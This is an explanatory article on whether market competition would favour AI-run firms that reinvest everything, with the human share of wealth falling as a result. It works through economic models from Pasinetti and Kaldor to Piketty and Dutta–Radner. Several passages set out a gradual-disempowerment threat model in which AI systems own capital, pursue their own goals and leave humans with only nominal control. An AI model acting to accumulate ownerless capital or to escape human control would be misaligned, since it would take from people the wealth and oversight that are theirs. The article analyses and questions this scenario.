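# Competitive selection of reinvesting AI firms and the shrinking human share of wealth

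## The argument and what it assumes

The competitive selection of reinvesting AI firms is a hypothetical process that could shrink the human share of the world's wealth once artificial intelligence (AI) does most of the work. The human share is the fraction of all net wealth whose benefits go to human beings, directly or through shares, funds and states. Firms that keep and reinvest all their earnings would outgrow firms that pay human owners, so capital from which no human draws anything would make up a growing part of the total. Ordinary competition would be enough to cause this, without theft or war.

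Capital can be AI-controlled without being ownerless. It is AI-controlled if AI systems decide how it is used, whoever holds legal title to it. It is ownerless if it sits in an entity in which no human has a claim to the profits or assets. For example, a pensioner whose savings are invested by an algorithm has AI-controlled capital, but she can still spend the proceeds.

### Profit, payouts and retained earnings

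A firm's profit is what remains of its sales after costs and taxes. The owner can take that money out or leave it in the firm. The example below covers one year at an invented firm with 1,000 dollars of capital, no debt, and 100 shares, each a claim to one hundredth of whatever the firm pays out.

| Item | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Output, after the cost of materials | 400 |
| Wages | −220 |
| Depreciation (wear on equipment) | −50 |
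| Taxes | −30 |
| **Profit** | **100** |
| Dividends to shareholders | −55 |
| **Retained earnings** | **45** |

The return on capital, yearly profit divided by the capital that earned it, is 10 percent. The payout ratio is 55 percent and the retention ratio is 45 percent. If the firm puts its retained earnings into new equipment, its capital grows by 4.5 percent over the year. Its capital would have grown by 10 percent if it had paid no dividend.

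The firm could also spend the 55 dollars on a buyback, a purchase of its own shares. For simplicity, this example assumes that investors value the firm at exactly what its capital is worth. Before any payout, that is 1,100 dollars, or 11 dollars a share, so the 55 dollars buys five shares. The sellers receive cash, and the other 95 shares are still worth 11 dollars each because the firm is now worth 1,045 dollars. If the firm pays out nothing, each of its 100 shares is also worth 11 dollars. Retention alone does not make the shareholders poorer, because they still own the profit inside the firm. Anyone who thinks that retention will make humans poorer relative to the rest of the economy therefore has to explain how shareholders lose their claim to that profit, or lose the use of it.

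### The premises

Laid out step by step, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Of two firms that earn the same return on capital, the one that retains more of its profit grows faster.
2. AI removes a firm's need to pay wages, and perhaps its need to please owners as well.
3. Capital in firms that pay neither workers nor owners stops serving human beings.
4. Therefore, as such firms outgrow the others, the human share of wealth falls.

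The table's link between retention and growth holds only if the firm can invest the extra 55 dollars as profitably as the first 45, and a firm that pays dividends cannot raise the same sum by selling new shares. Even then, competition need not lead to AI ownership, because a firm with human shareholders can retain just as much.

The claim about wages is the easier part of the argument to believe. According to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, capital's share of income in developed countries has historically moved between 20 and 40 percent. Extra machines are worth little without people to run them, so accumulating them raised wages and lowered the return on capital. Robots that could do every job would end this dependence on workers, and the share of income going to the robots' owners would rise towards 100 percent. In the essay, however, those owners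 are people. Without heavy taxes on capital, nearly all wealth ends up with those who were richest at the transition or their heirs, and among them, with those who save most and invest for long-run returns. As in the argument about AI firms, those who save more outgrow those who consume more, but here the result is extreme inequality among humans, with no fall in the human share of wealth.

The argument therefore depends on the owners. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*, a blog essay that its author calls speculative, describes a hypothetical battery maker that replaces its inventor, staff and chief executive with algorithms. An algorithm-run venture fund then holds its shares, and its customers are other automated firms. Part of the reasoning is that hedge fund managers grow rich by taking a cut of investors' money, so a fund that took no cut would have an edge. That seems right about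 managers, but it doesn't apply to owners, because a manager's fee reduces what the investor gets, while a dividend goes to the investor.

The essay also raises an objection to its own scenario: humans should remain the stockholders of last resort. Some human had to put up the money for the first firm, and if that firm invests in others, the chain of ownership still ends in a person, though the author asks, "is this right?" He allows for exceptions, such as a rich philanthropist who endows an automated charity to fund mathematics forever. Perhaps 0.1 percent of the preferences driving the economy would then be a hard-coded liking for mathematics. He considers this harmless because the charity would only be as powerful as its share of the money. But by the argument from retention, that share will grow if the endowment spends a smaller fraction of its wealth than humans do and earns the same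 return on the rest.

### A thought experiment about firms without owners

The ecologist Salvador Pueyo set out nearly the full argument in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), published in the *Journal of Cleaner Production*. He calls it a thought experiment. In it, superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes humans in pursuing virtually every goal, arrives after engineers have worked out how to give it the goals they intend. Pueyo also assumes that political and technological constraints are nearly absent. Governments are neoliberal, by which he means that they create and support markets but avoid interfering in them, and technology is close to the best that could ever exist.

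Within this setting he draws on a line of economists, John Kenneth Galbraith among them, who hold that firms tend to maximize their growth and that growth depends critically on retained earnings. Nobody has to program an AI to want growth. Firms that retain more come to make up more of the economy, much as in natural selection, whatever their managers intend. Pueyo writes the retained earnings of all firms together as

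$$RE = F_E(R, L, K) - w \cdot L - (i + \delta) \cdot K - g$$

- *RE* is what all firms retain over a period. It is a flow, like the 45 dollars in the table, and not the stock that builds up from retaining earnings year after year.
- *F* is the production function, which gives the output that firms obtain from natural resources *R*, labour *L* and capital *K*, with intelligent machines counted as capital. The subscript *E* stands for environmental conditions, which also affect output.
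- *w* stands for wages, so that *w·L* is the wage bill.
- *i* is the return on capital, dividends and interest, that firms pay to households.
- *δ* is depreciation.
- *g* is the net tax that firms pay to governments.

All the terms except *RE*, *F* and *g* are vectors (lists of numbers), with one entry for each type of resource, labour, capital and so on. With a single type of each, the invented firm's figures satisfy the equation: 400 − 220 − (0.055 + 0.05) × 1,000 − 30 = 45.

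Selection then acts on every term that reduces *RE*. Labour might fall to zero, though Pueyo is less sure of this than most writers on automation. Machines depend on scarce minerals and human bodies do not, so people could remain cheaper for some tasks. Wages would drop to whatever keeps workers alive and working, or to nothing if human labour cannot compete. Governments would negotiate the level of taxes with firms. Firms' demand for investment goods would replace consumer demand. Pueyo thinks this demand would serve no purpose and would persist simply because the fastest-growing firms generate it.

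Owners fare no better in this argument. He notes that people hold shares for reasons other than consumption, and that firms could exploit those reasons to pay them less, although advertising has the opposite effect by making owners want cash to spend. But he thinks that firms paying profits to households would "probably be outcompeted by firms with no effective ownership" (legally, nonprofits) or by firms that other firms own. Payments between firms cancel out in the total, so *i* can fall to zero.

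Pueyo's evidence that the economy does not need its owners is thin. He grants that owners may still help allocate resources, but points out that automated systems already determined between half and two thirds of US share trading in the years before he wrote. Those systems traded on somebody's behalf, so their success suggests that humans are not needed to pick shares, but doesn't show that the economy can do without human owners. The argument also has a gap, because its equation covers all firms together while selection acts on each firm separately. Pueyo partly concedes this by leaving open whether the fastest growth for each firm would add up to the fastest growth for the whole economy.

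He also considers milder scenarios, in which governments try to secure humans a share of the output, but doubts they would last. He argues that globalization makes it hard to take power back from markets, and that nobody knows how to write rules for this kind of software. He also compares humans who drew profits from such firms to parasites, because they would live off entities that surpass them in information and capacity for control. Parasites in nature die in large numbers and survive as a group by breeding intensively, which he cannot imagine shareholders doing. He concludes that payments to humans would be an ecological anomaly and probably unstable under competition.

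The comparison leaves out shareholders' legal rights. Unlike a tapeworm, a shareholder has an enforceable claim, and can vote for directors and go to court. A government devoted to markets would presumably protect those rights vigorously. Pueyo's political assumption removes the taxes and regulations that might slow the process, but not the property rights that most directly block it. He does expect government decisions to become increasingly automated, leaving human policy makers with at most nominal power. Enforcement might then fail, but that is a further assumption about the state, which does not follow from competition between firms.

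### Title, cash and control

In Pueyo's equation, *i* measures cash. It would be zero if firms had no owners, but also if humans owned all the firms and chose to leave all the profit in them.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, discusses a case that helps to separate ownership, control and cash: corporations that an AI runs and a human owns. The human legally owns the assets, the AI has day-to-day control, and the human decides whether to take out cash. She might take out all of the corporation's assets as dividends and wind it up, or, if it is doing well, let the AI use some of the assets for its own goals as a kind of salary. In a year when she takes nothing, she receives no cash and makes no business decisions, but she still owns everything. She has lost nothing as long as she can still take the assets out in practice.

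Legal ownership of AI firms might not keep humans in control of them. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), an essay about a slow and peaceful transition to an AI economy, starts from shareholders' weak position relative to managers, who know far more about the business and have more reason to attend to it. AI managers would widen that gap, and the essay raises the possibility that humans pass a practical point of no return while share registers still list them as owners. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* points out that a property right is also often just a database entry that the state stands ready to enforce, and that most economic models take this enforcement for granted. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any work a human can.) The models also assume that profit goes to human owners who consume it, which would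 no longer hold if AI systems owned capital and had their own goals to spend the profit on.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank proposals for sharing the gains from AI by how much control they give citizens. A universal basic income gives people cash but leaves the capital, and most of the control over it, with others. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder. Under universal basic capital, people own shares themselves, with or without voting rights. One worry behind the ranking is that people without control will receive cash only as long as those with control keep paying it. Trammell and Ho suggest this may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already maintain large transfers to elderly and disabled people, whose labour the market values little.

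### A smaller share of a larger economy

The usual terms for the outcome come from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which describes how incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state. In *relative disempowerment* people keep their wealth in absolute terms but lose relative influence over the economy, while in *absolute disempowerment* they lose the wealth too. The paper covers how competitive pressure would lower wages and the labour share in more detail than how AI systems would come to hold capital. On the latter, it offers little beyond a passing remark that some of them may in effect own themselves. It therefore describes the outcome that the argument from retention predicts but does little to establish that this outcome would occur.

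*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that human investors cannot know exactly what each AI venture will earn, so they cannot charge it the full value of the capital they provide. Independent AI agents would keep the difference and reinvest it, and even a loss of 1 percent in each round of growth would shrink the original owners' share geometrically. The essay compares these owners to the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital when the Industrial Revolution began but lost its dominance as new fortunes grew in factories and railways. Those fortunes went to other people, however. For the human share to fall, AI agents must be able to keep what they earn, and the essay itself acknowledges that there is little direct economic incentive to build such agents instead of ones that serve their owners.

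Even if the human share of wealth did shrink, people could still get richer. Suppose humans hold 90 of the world's 100 units of wealth, and some decades later hold 180 out of 1,000. Their share has dropped from 90 percent to 18 percent, but their wealth has doubled, and if they spend the same fraction of it each year, so has their consumption. The essay predicts something like this, with humans living in great abundance as their share of the economy shrinks towards zero.

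The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that even a minute fraction of an astronomically large economy would be a fortune. Pueyo replies that this depends on what the fortune can buy. If growth is mostly in the virtual sphere while land and energy still limit the supply of food and other essentials, people will be bidding against automated firms for the same scarce resources, and an income that is tiny relative to everyone else's will buy only a tiny amount of them. He cites the role of biofuel demand in recent famines.

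## How a gap in growth rates changes shares of wealth

If ownerless firms reinvest everything and people do not, the human share of wealth could fall within decades, over centuries or hardly at all. The outcome depends on how much people consume, and on whether they consume more as they grow richer. The basic arithmetic is short, and economists worked out the harder cases long ago for workers and capitalists, and for patient and impatient families. Their results carry over to ownerless firms because they require only that one group saves more than another.

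### The share equation

Let *H* be the wealth of all humans and *A* the capital of ownerless firms. Both earn a yearly return *r*. The firms reinvest everything, while humans earn no wages and consume a fraction *c* of their wealth each year. Human wealth then grows at the rate *r* − *c* and the firms' capital at the rate *r*, so the ratio of one to the other falls at the rate *c*:

$$\frac{H(t)}{A(t)} = \frac{H(0)}{A(0)}\,e^{-ct}$$

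The return cancels out of the ratio of human to AI wealth, so faster growth for everyone does not affect the ratio. If humans start with 99 percent of all wealth and consume a fraction *c* of their wealth each year, the ratio falls from 99 to 1 to 1 to 1 after ln(99)/*c* years. That is about 153 years if they consume 3 percent a year, and 46 years if they consume 10 percent.

The human share, *h* = *H*/(*H* + *A*), falls by *c·h*·(1 − *h*) a year, which is very little at first. At 3 percent consumption, humans with 99 percent of wealth lose about 0.03 percentage points in a year, while humans with 50 percent lose 0.75. The share takes about 80 years to fall from 99 percent to 90, then another 73 to reach 50. For the first few decades, the decline would be hard to distinguish from noise in the data.

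If the two groups also earn different returns, the difference adds to the gap. If firms earned 2 percentage points more than human investors, a gap of 3 percent would become 5 percent, and the human share would fall to half of all wealth after 92 years. Payouts count towards *c* only if people consume them. A shareholder who uses a dividend to buy other shares does not change human wealth, so *c* can be low even when the payout ratio is high.

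At a return of 20 percent and a consumption rate of 3 percent, human wealth would be about 200 billion times larger by the time the human share reached one half. It is hard to believe any economy could grow that much before running short of land, energy or materials. So if returns are very high, growth would probably slow long before the human share fell to one half. The human share would keep falling after growth slowed, though, and once *r* dropped below *c*, human wealth would also shrink in absolute terms.

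### Consumption that lags behind wealth

People whose wealth has grown a thousandfold may not want to consume a thousand times as much. Suppose instead that humans consume a fixed amount *C* each year, however rich they become. Their wealth is then

$$H(t) = \left(H(0) - \frac{C}{r}\right)e^{rt} + \frac{C}{r}$$

If humans start with wealth of 100 and the firms with 1, both earn 20 percent a year, and humans consume 3 a year, then a fund of 15 covers human consumption forever, because 20 percent of 15 is 3. The remaining 85 compounds at the same rate as the firms' wealth. The ratio of human wealth to the firms' wealth therefore falls from 100 to 1 towards a limit of 85 to 1, and the human share falls from 99.0 percent towards 98.8 percent.

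When human consumption is fixed, a higher return protects humans because they need less capital to pay for it. At a 5 percent return they need 60, and their share of wealth settles at 97.6 percent. At 3 percent they need all 100 of their capital, so their wealth never grows and their share goes to zero as the firms expand.

In general, the long-run ratio equals human wealth minus the present value of all future human consumption, divided by the firms' initial capital. The present value is the sum people would have to invest today to pay for all of that consumption. The human share can stay above zero even if consumption grows. If consumption starts at 3 and rises by 15 percent a year while capital earns 20 percent, its present value is 60, and the share again settles at 97.6 percent. But if people consume a constant fraction of their wealth, however small, the present value of their consumption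 equals their entire wealth, so their share goes to zero.

Many models assume that people consume a fixed fraction of their income. Under that assumption, a higher return raises consumption relative to wealth and speeds up the decline in the human share. The table starts from a human share of about 99 percent.

| What humans consume each year | Return of 5 percent | Return of 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
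| 3 percent of their wealth | Down to half in 153 years | Down to half in 153 years |
| 60 percent of their income | Down to half in 153 years | Down to half in 38 years |
| A fixed amount, 3 percent of their initial wealth | Share settles at 97.6 percent | Share settles at 98.8 percent |

The evidence is mixed on whether consumption would lag behind wealth as people get richer. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, notes that the rich save a larger fraction of their income than the poor, and that this holds all the way up the income distribution, which suggests that consumption would lag. But a comparison of rich and poor at one moment is weak evidence about a society in which everyone gets richer. In the 1940s the economist Simon Kuznets found that Americans had saved a roughly constant fraction of national income since the late nineteenth century, although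 they had become far better off.

Economists often model households with logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. Such households consume a constant fraction of their wealth each year, equal to their rate of impatience (the extra return they want for postponing consumption by a year). The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, puts that rate at perhaps 3 to 5 percent. If humans behaved this way, their share of all wealth would fall to half in 92 to 153 years.

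### Wages as a source of new wealth

The calculations so far leave out wages. Nicholas Kaldor brought them in with a 1956 paper on the distribution of income, in which people save a larger fraction of profits than of wages. With total wages *W*, profits *P*, income *Y* and saving rates *s*<sub>w</sub> and *s*<sub>p</sub>, saving is *s*<sub>w</sub>*W* + *s*<sub>p</sub>*P*. It has to equal investment *I*, which fixes the share of profits in income:

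$$\frac{P}{Y} = \frac{I/Y - s_w}{s_p - s_w}$$

If people save 10 percent of wages and 60 percent of profits, and the economy invests 25 percent of its income, profits make up 30 percent of income. Kaldor later explained that he attributed the high saving rate out of profits to companies retaining part of their income, not to the habits of rich people.

Luigi Pasinetti pointed out in 1962 that workers who save come to own capital, and then receive profits too. He divided society into workers, who earn wages and a return on their savings, and capitalists, who live on profits alone. In steady growth the capital of both classes grows at the same rate *g* as the economy. The capitalists' capital grows at *s*<sub>c</sub>*r*, their saving rate times the profit rate, so

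$$r = \frac{g}{s_c}$$

With growth of 3 percent and capitalists who save 60 percent of their income, the profit rate is 5 percent, however thrifty the workers are. The workers' saving rate affects only how much of the capital they own:

$$\frac{K_w}{K} = \frac{s_w}{s_c - s_w}\cdot\frac{W}{P}$$

If wages are 70 percent of income and workers save 10 percent of what they receive, they own 47 percent of the capital.

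Paul Samuelson and Franco Modigliani showed in 1966 that this breaks down if the workers' saving rate exceeds the capitalists' saving rate times the profit share, or 18 percent in the example. If workers save, say, 20 percent of their income, their capital outgrows the capitalists', and the capitalists' share shrinks toward zero even though they save 60 percent of their own income. This is possible because workers can also save out of wages, which don't depend on how much capital they already have.

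The next table treats all humans as the workers and ownerless firms that save everything as the capitalists. It gives the long-run human share of capital, taking the wage share as given.

| Human saving rate | Wages are 70 percent of income | Wages are 30 percent of income | No wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 26 percent | 5 percent | 0 |
| 20 percent | 58 percent | 11 percent | 0 |
| 30 percent | 100 percent | 18 percent | 0 |

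Without wages, humans keep their share only if they too save all their income. If they save less, the ratio of their wealth to the firms' falls at the rate (1 − *s*<sub>w</sub>)*r*, which is their consumption as a fraction of their wealth. With wages at 70 percent of income, humans who saved a fifth of their income could live alongside such firms indefinitely and still own most of the capital. The disappearance of wages therefore matters to the argument both because people lose income and because wages are how people without capital acquire some.

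### Patience and returns

Kaldor and Pasinetti took saving rates as given. In 1928 Frank Ramsey let families choose how much to save and suggested that, if some cared more about the future than others, the thrifty would end up rich and the rest at subsistence. Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. Households in his model cannot borrow against future wages, and in the long run the most patient one owns all the capital while the others live on wages. The most patient household keeps investing until the return on capital falls to the minimum it requires for postponing consumption, say 2 percent. A household that requires 4 percent runs its wealth down to nothing.

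A firm that never pays anything out behaves like a household with no impatience. In Becker's setting, it would keep investing until an additional machine earned only enough to cover its depreciation. Human investors would then earn almost nothing on their capital, and those who drew on it for consumption would become poorer in absolute terms. They would still earn wages, because labour in this model remains necessary and becomes more valuable as machines multiply. Full automation would eliminate those wages, but it would probably also keep the return on capital from falling so far.

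Differences in returns can concentrate wealth even among equally patient people. *Capital Management and Wealth Inequality* (Best and Dogra, 2023) models households that can raise their return by spending time managing their wealth. An extra 5 percentage points earns $50 million a year on a billion dollars but only $500 on $10,000, so the poorer person would do better to take a job. In the long run, most households in the model own nothing and work full time, while a small minority manages all the capital. A narrower gap in returns makes this long-run inequality worse, because people must then be richer before managing their wealth is worth the time.

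In Best and Dogra's model, households cannot trade their investment plans, so a poor household cannot buy a rich one's expertise. Whether better AI investors would reduce the human share likewise depends on whether people can buy their expertise. If people can hire those investors for a modest fee, the return goes to the people. The two economists also find that a society would do best to let a few people manage everyone's capital and transfer most of the income to the rest, roughly as a social wealth fund does.

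Risk complicates the comparison, because the *r* in the share equation must be a compound growth rate. An investment that gains 50 percent or loses 40 percent each year with equal chance has an average return of 5 percent, but over many years it shrinks by about 5 percent a year. Trammell and Patel point to the Kelly rule, a formula for investing that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Leaving aside some technicalities, if everyone saves the same fraction and has the same opportunities, investors who come close to the rule end up with almost all the wealth. An AI firm could therefore outgrow human investors by taking better-judged risks, even if it retains no larger a fraction of its returns than they do.

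### Piketty and the correction that automation may remove

Thomas Piketty popularized a related mechanism in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). When the return on capital *r* exceeds the economy's growth rate *g*, inherited wealth can grow faster than wages and output even if its owners consume much of the return. If *r* is 5 percent and *g* is 1 percent, they need to save only a fifth of their capital income for their wealth to keep pace with the economy. This saving rate, *g*/*r*, comes from rearranging Pasinetti's formula.

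The condition that *r* exceeds *g* compares the return on wealth with the growth of the whole economy, so it does not show which owners gain share from others. Human shareholders and ownerless firms could both earn 5 percent in an economy growing at 1 percent, and *r* would exceed *g* for both. Piketty gave separate reasons to expect wealth to concentrate: the rich save more and earn higher returns. He found, for example, that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010.

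His critics thought accumulation had always corrected itself because capital and labour were complements, so extra machines lowered the return on capital and raised wages. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change their ratio of capital to labour when the relative price of the two changes by 1 percent. If it is below 1, accumulation lowers capital's share of income. Trammell and Patel agree with the critics about the past, citing a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that consistently found, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour. In Pasinetti's terms, accumulation raised *W* relative to *P*, which gave workers the means to buy more of the capital.

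In December 2025 Trammell and Patel argued that full automation would remove this correction because machines would no longer depend on workers. Young people now acquire capital that older generations do not own by saving from their wages, and founders of new firms build fortunes that depend little on existing ones. Both ways of acquiring capital would end once machines did the work and founded the firms.

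If everyone then paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction, earned the same return and suffered no shocks, inequality would be extreme but stable. Trammell and Patel imagine a Gini coefficient for income of 0.95, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person receives everything. The highest recorded national figure is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Any lasting difference in saving would make inequality even worse. Trammell and Patel also expect large investors to earn more than small ones, partly because private companies account for much of the fastest growth.

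The savers Trammell and Patel describe are people, or institutions that people set up. They come closest to describing ownerless capital when they predict that foundations and charitable trusts will receive a growing share of income, especially those committed to spending slowly. American foundations must generally spend 5 percent of their assets a year, and Trammell and Patel think this minimum will matter little once returns are many times higher. The share equation doesn't support that, because the return cancels out. A foundation that spent 5 percent of its assets a year would grow more slowly than the wealth of households that consumed 3 percent of theirs, however high the return they both earned. It would grow faster only if households consumed a larger share of their wealth as the return rose, as they do when they consume a fixed fraction of their income.

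### Three replies

Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income, but thinks that a share of 100 percent is a much stronger claim. Either machines must replace people perfectly in every task, or capital must grow without limit relative to labour. Unlimited growth requires that

$$m > \delta + \rho$$

where *m* is the level to which the yearly product of an extra unit of capital sinks as capital becomes abundant, *δ* is depreciation and *ρ* is savers' impatience. The fast progress that makes machines good substitutes for workers also makes last year's machines obsolete, which raises *δ*. If depreciation is 30 percent and impatience 3 percent, capital has to go on producing more than 33 percent of its value a year, however much of it there is. If it ever produces less, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share of income at 70 or 80 percent.

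This would help workers a good deal but might do little for the human share of wealth. If wages settled at 30 percent of income and humans saved a fifth of what they received, ownerless firms that saved everything would still end up with 89 percent of the capital. The 3 percent for impatience also applies only to savers who would like to consume. Firms that never pay out would keep investing until the net return was zero, so in Albrecht's example only the 30 percent for depreciation would limit them.

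The technology analyst Ben Thompson also discusses the essay in *AI and the Human Condition*. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he calls the logic sound but expects people to keep preferring human-made content and human connection even when AI can do every job. Trammell and Patel anticipate something like this. Their argument can hold even if machines don't take every job, as long as machines offer alternatives close enough that buyers don't move most of their spending to the human version.

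The human share of wealth also depends on who buys human work. When people pay other people, the money stays within *H*. Suppose humans consume 3 percent of their wealth a year but pay a third of that to each other for work. The net outflow is then 2 percent a year, and the human share takes 230 years instead of 153 to fall from 99 percent to half. People's preference for human work would therefore slow the decline, but the decline would stop only if the firms wanted human work too, or if people spent on almost nothing else.

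In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that the conclusion of Trammell and Patel's essay follows easily from its premises, which he considers absurd. They include the unstated assumptions that humans remain the main holders of capital and that property rights survive at any scale. If AI systems may own capital, he argues, they will end up with all of it, because the best returns will go to the systems told to seek them. He finds it funny that Trammell and Patel foresee rich charitable trusts but not rich AIs. He also objects to Albrecht's approach, because he thinks it makes no sense to ask how readily firms swap workers for machines once machines have replaced all the workers.

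Mowshowitz is right that the essay assumes human ownership without defending it. But he is too quick to infer AI ownership from high returns, since an AI told to maximize returns may be earning them for the person who instructed it. He does raise a problem with simply forbidding AI systems to own capital, because without property rights they would find it very hard to operate and transact.

### Saving more before AI arrives

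If people saw their share slipping away, they might save more. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models how households would behave while they wait for an AI that replaces all human labour and raises productivity growth to 30 percent a year. When it arrives, each household receives a slice of the AI labour that depends on its wealth at that moment:

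$$l_i = \frac{(k_i/K)^{\lambda}}{\int_0^1 (k_j/K)^{\lambda}\,dj}$$

Here *k*<sub>i</sub> is the household's capital, *K* is average capital, and *λ* measures how strongly a household's AI labour depends on its wealth. If *λ* is 0, every household gets the same amount. With *λ* = 1, a household that is 10 percent richer than another gets 10 percent more AI labour, and with *λ* = 2 it gets 21 percent more.

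The total amount of AI labour is fixed, so households compete for shares of it. With *λ* = 1, they start by saving about 80 percent of the economy's output. One-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, depending on whose forecasts of AI's arrival the households believe, compared with about 3 percent when *λ* is 0. Capital earns less as it accumulates, but a household that lends money gives up a chance to gain a larger share of AI labour and wants compensation. All the households are identical and save the same amount, so none gains a larger share. Maresca describes this as a form of prisoner's dilemma and concedes that the saving rates are extreme.

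The extra saving would not cancel out in this way if humans were competing with ownerless firms. If all humans cut their consumption from 3 percent of their wealth to 1 percent, their share of total wealth would take about 460 years to fall from 99 percent to half, instead of 153. But in Maresca's model, households compete by saving only until the AI arrives, because each household's slice is fixed from then on. They have no special reason to keep saving heavily afterwards, when ownerless firms would be growing.

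### A simulation with an outside owner

Wossnig (2026) tracks who owns the capital of an automating country over 600 periods in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*. The simulation divides owners into residents and foreigners and has no ownerless firms, but the foreigners can to some extent stand in for AI systems. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) observe in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that the people of a country lose the same income whether it goes to foreigners or to autonomous AI systems. Their framework assumes that inequality in the ownership of each kind of asset stays constant, so it cannot show how AI systems would come to hold more.

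In the simpler version of the simulation, foreigners start with 60 percent of the capital and reinvest most of what they earn. Even with no tax on them, their share drops below 5 percent by about period 170. Residents save part of their income, and the state runs surpluses. Both buy the new shares that firms issue, which dilutes the foreign stake.

The result reverses when Wossnig gives the foreign owner a monopoly on AI. The owner charges well above cost and collects a rent of about 13 percent of the country's output each period. If nobody taxes the rent and the owner reinvests it in local firms, foreigners end up with about 70 percent of the capital. If the rent grows as automation deepens, they end up with between 82 and 99 percent. If the owner instead takes the whole rent home as goods, the foreign share falls to zero, but output drops to roughly three quarters of its level under full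 reinvestment.

Like wages for Pasinetti's workers, the rent gives the foreign owner new savings that do not depend on the capital already held. Wossnig assumed the size of the rent rather than estimating it, and he notes that the leading AI companies still run at a loss and that competition could erode such a rent. In the simpler version, foreigners also reinvested heavily but lost almost everything they had. In this simulation at least, reinvestment raised the foreigners' share only when they also had an income that the residents could not compete away.

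## Whether markets select for firms that keep their earnings

The share equation assumes that ownerless firms reinvest everything. Pueyo also claimed that competition would fill the economy with such firms, because they would outgrow firms that pay households. Economists have argued about market selection since 1950, mostly to justify the assumption that firms maximize profit. Their models partly support his claim, but the results depend heavily on what counts as profit and on whether firms can raise outside money.

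### Growth from inside and outside the firm

A firm's capital grows by what the firm retains plus what it raises from investors and lenders. As a yearly rate,

$$g = b\,r + f$$

where *b* is the retention ratio, *r* is the return on capital, and *f* is new outside money as a fraction of existing capital.

Suppose two firms each start with 100 units of capital and earn 10 percent a year. One pays out 40 percent of its profit and grows at 6 percent, while the other pays out nothing and grows at 10 percent. After 50 years the paying firm has 1,842 units and the retaining firm has 11,739, about 6.4 times as much.

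That result holds only if *f* is zero. If the paying firm sells enough new shares each year to replace what it paid out, it also grows at 10 percent, and the two firms stay the same size. Even if selling the shares used up 5 percent of the money raised, the retaining firm would be only about 10 percent larger after 50 years.

The original shareholders of the dividend-paying firm still fall behind if they spend their dividends. If they buy none of the new shares, and new investors pay what the capital is worth, the original shareholders end up with 16 percent of the firm. That stake is worth 1,842 units, the same as if the firm had never raised money. The difference in growth is now between people who spent and people who invested, and if the investors are human, humans still own the whole firm. Competition therefore favours firms that retain earnings only to the extent that outside capital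 is scarce or expensive.

### From Alchian to Winter

The economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that economics could do without the assumption that firms know how to maximize profit, because profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones disappear, whatever their reasoning. Success depends on doing better than competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf." Stephen Enke added in 1951 that, with enough competition, only firms that came close to maximizing profit would survive.

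Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a business whose behaviour happens to maximize returns will prosper and acquire the resources to expand, while any other can survive only if somebody adds resources from outside. He concluded that economists may treat firms as if they all maximized profit.

Blume and Easley's (2007) survey, *Market Competition and Selection*, traces the first worked-out mechanism of market selection to Sidney Winter, who wrote on it in 1964 and 1971, and with Richard Nelson in 1982. In Winter's account, firms pay for expansion out of retained earnings. Those that maximize profit have the most to retain, so they grow fastest and come to dominate. In Nelson and Winter's version, prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology, so one way of running a firm is always the best.

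Winter's firms grow at different rates because they earn different returns, while Pueyo's differ in how much of their earnings they retain, so a model can support Winter without supporting Pueyo. *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition* (Luo, 2009) presents such a model. Each firm picks an output at random when it enters the market, never changes it, and leaves once its accumulated profits turn negative. If firms are small enough, entry is cheap enough and enough time passes, almost all the survivors are firms that happened to pick the most profitable output and also had the best technology and market conditions, even though no firm tries to maximize anything. But no firm in the model pays a dividend or uses its profit to expand, so the result doesn't show whether paying out earnings puts a firm at a disadvantage.

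### A model in which profit maximizers die out

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached almost the opposite conclusion from Friedman. In their model, firms that maximize profit are certain to fail, and after a long time nearly all the surviving firms are ones that did not maximize profit.

In the simplest version, an entrepreneur starts with a cash reserve *y*. Earnings are random, with a mean of *m* and a variance of *s* per year. She can withdraw money for herself and her investors but cannot put it back. At time *t* the reserve is

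$$Y(t) = y + X(t) - W(t)$$

where *X* is total earnings so far and *W* is total withdrawals. The firm fails the first time the reserve reaches zero.

Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected present value of withdrawals. They considered using earnings instead, but an entrepreneur who maximized the present value of earnings would never withdraw anything, because withdrawals only bring failure closer. Her investors would then never receive a return, which Dutta and Radner found unacceptable as a meaning of profit. Pueyo expects a firm very similar to hers to win.

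The best withdrawal rule follows from what a dollar is worth inside the firm. When the reserve is low, an extra dollar is worth more than a dollar because it may save the firm. As the reserve grows, this insurance value shrinks, until at some level *B* a dollar inside is worth exactly a dollar outside. The entrepreneur should withdraw nothing below *B* and everything above it. If investors discount the future at a rate *ρ*,

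$$B = \frac{2}{\theta + \lambda}\,\ln\frac{\lambda}{\theta}$$

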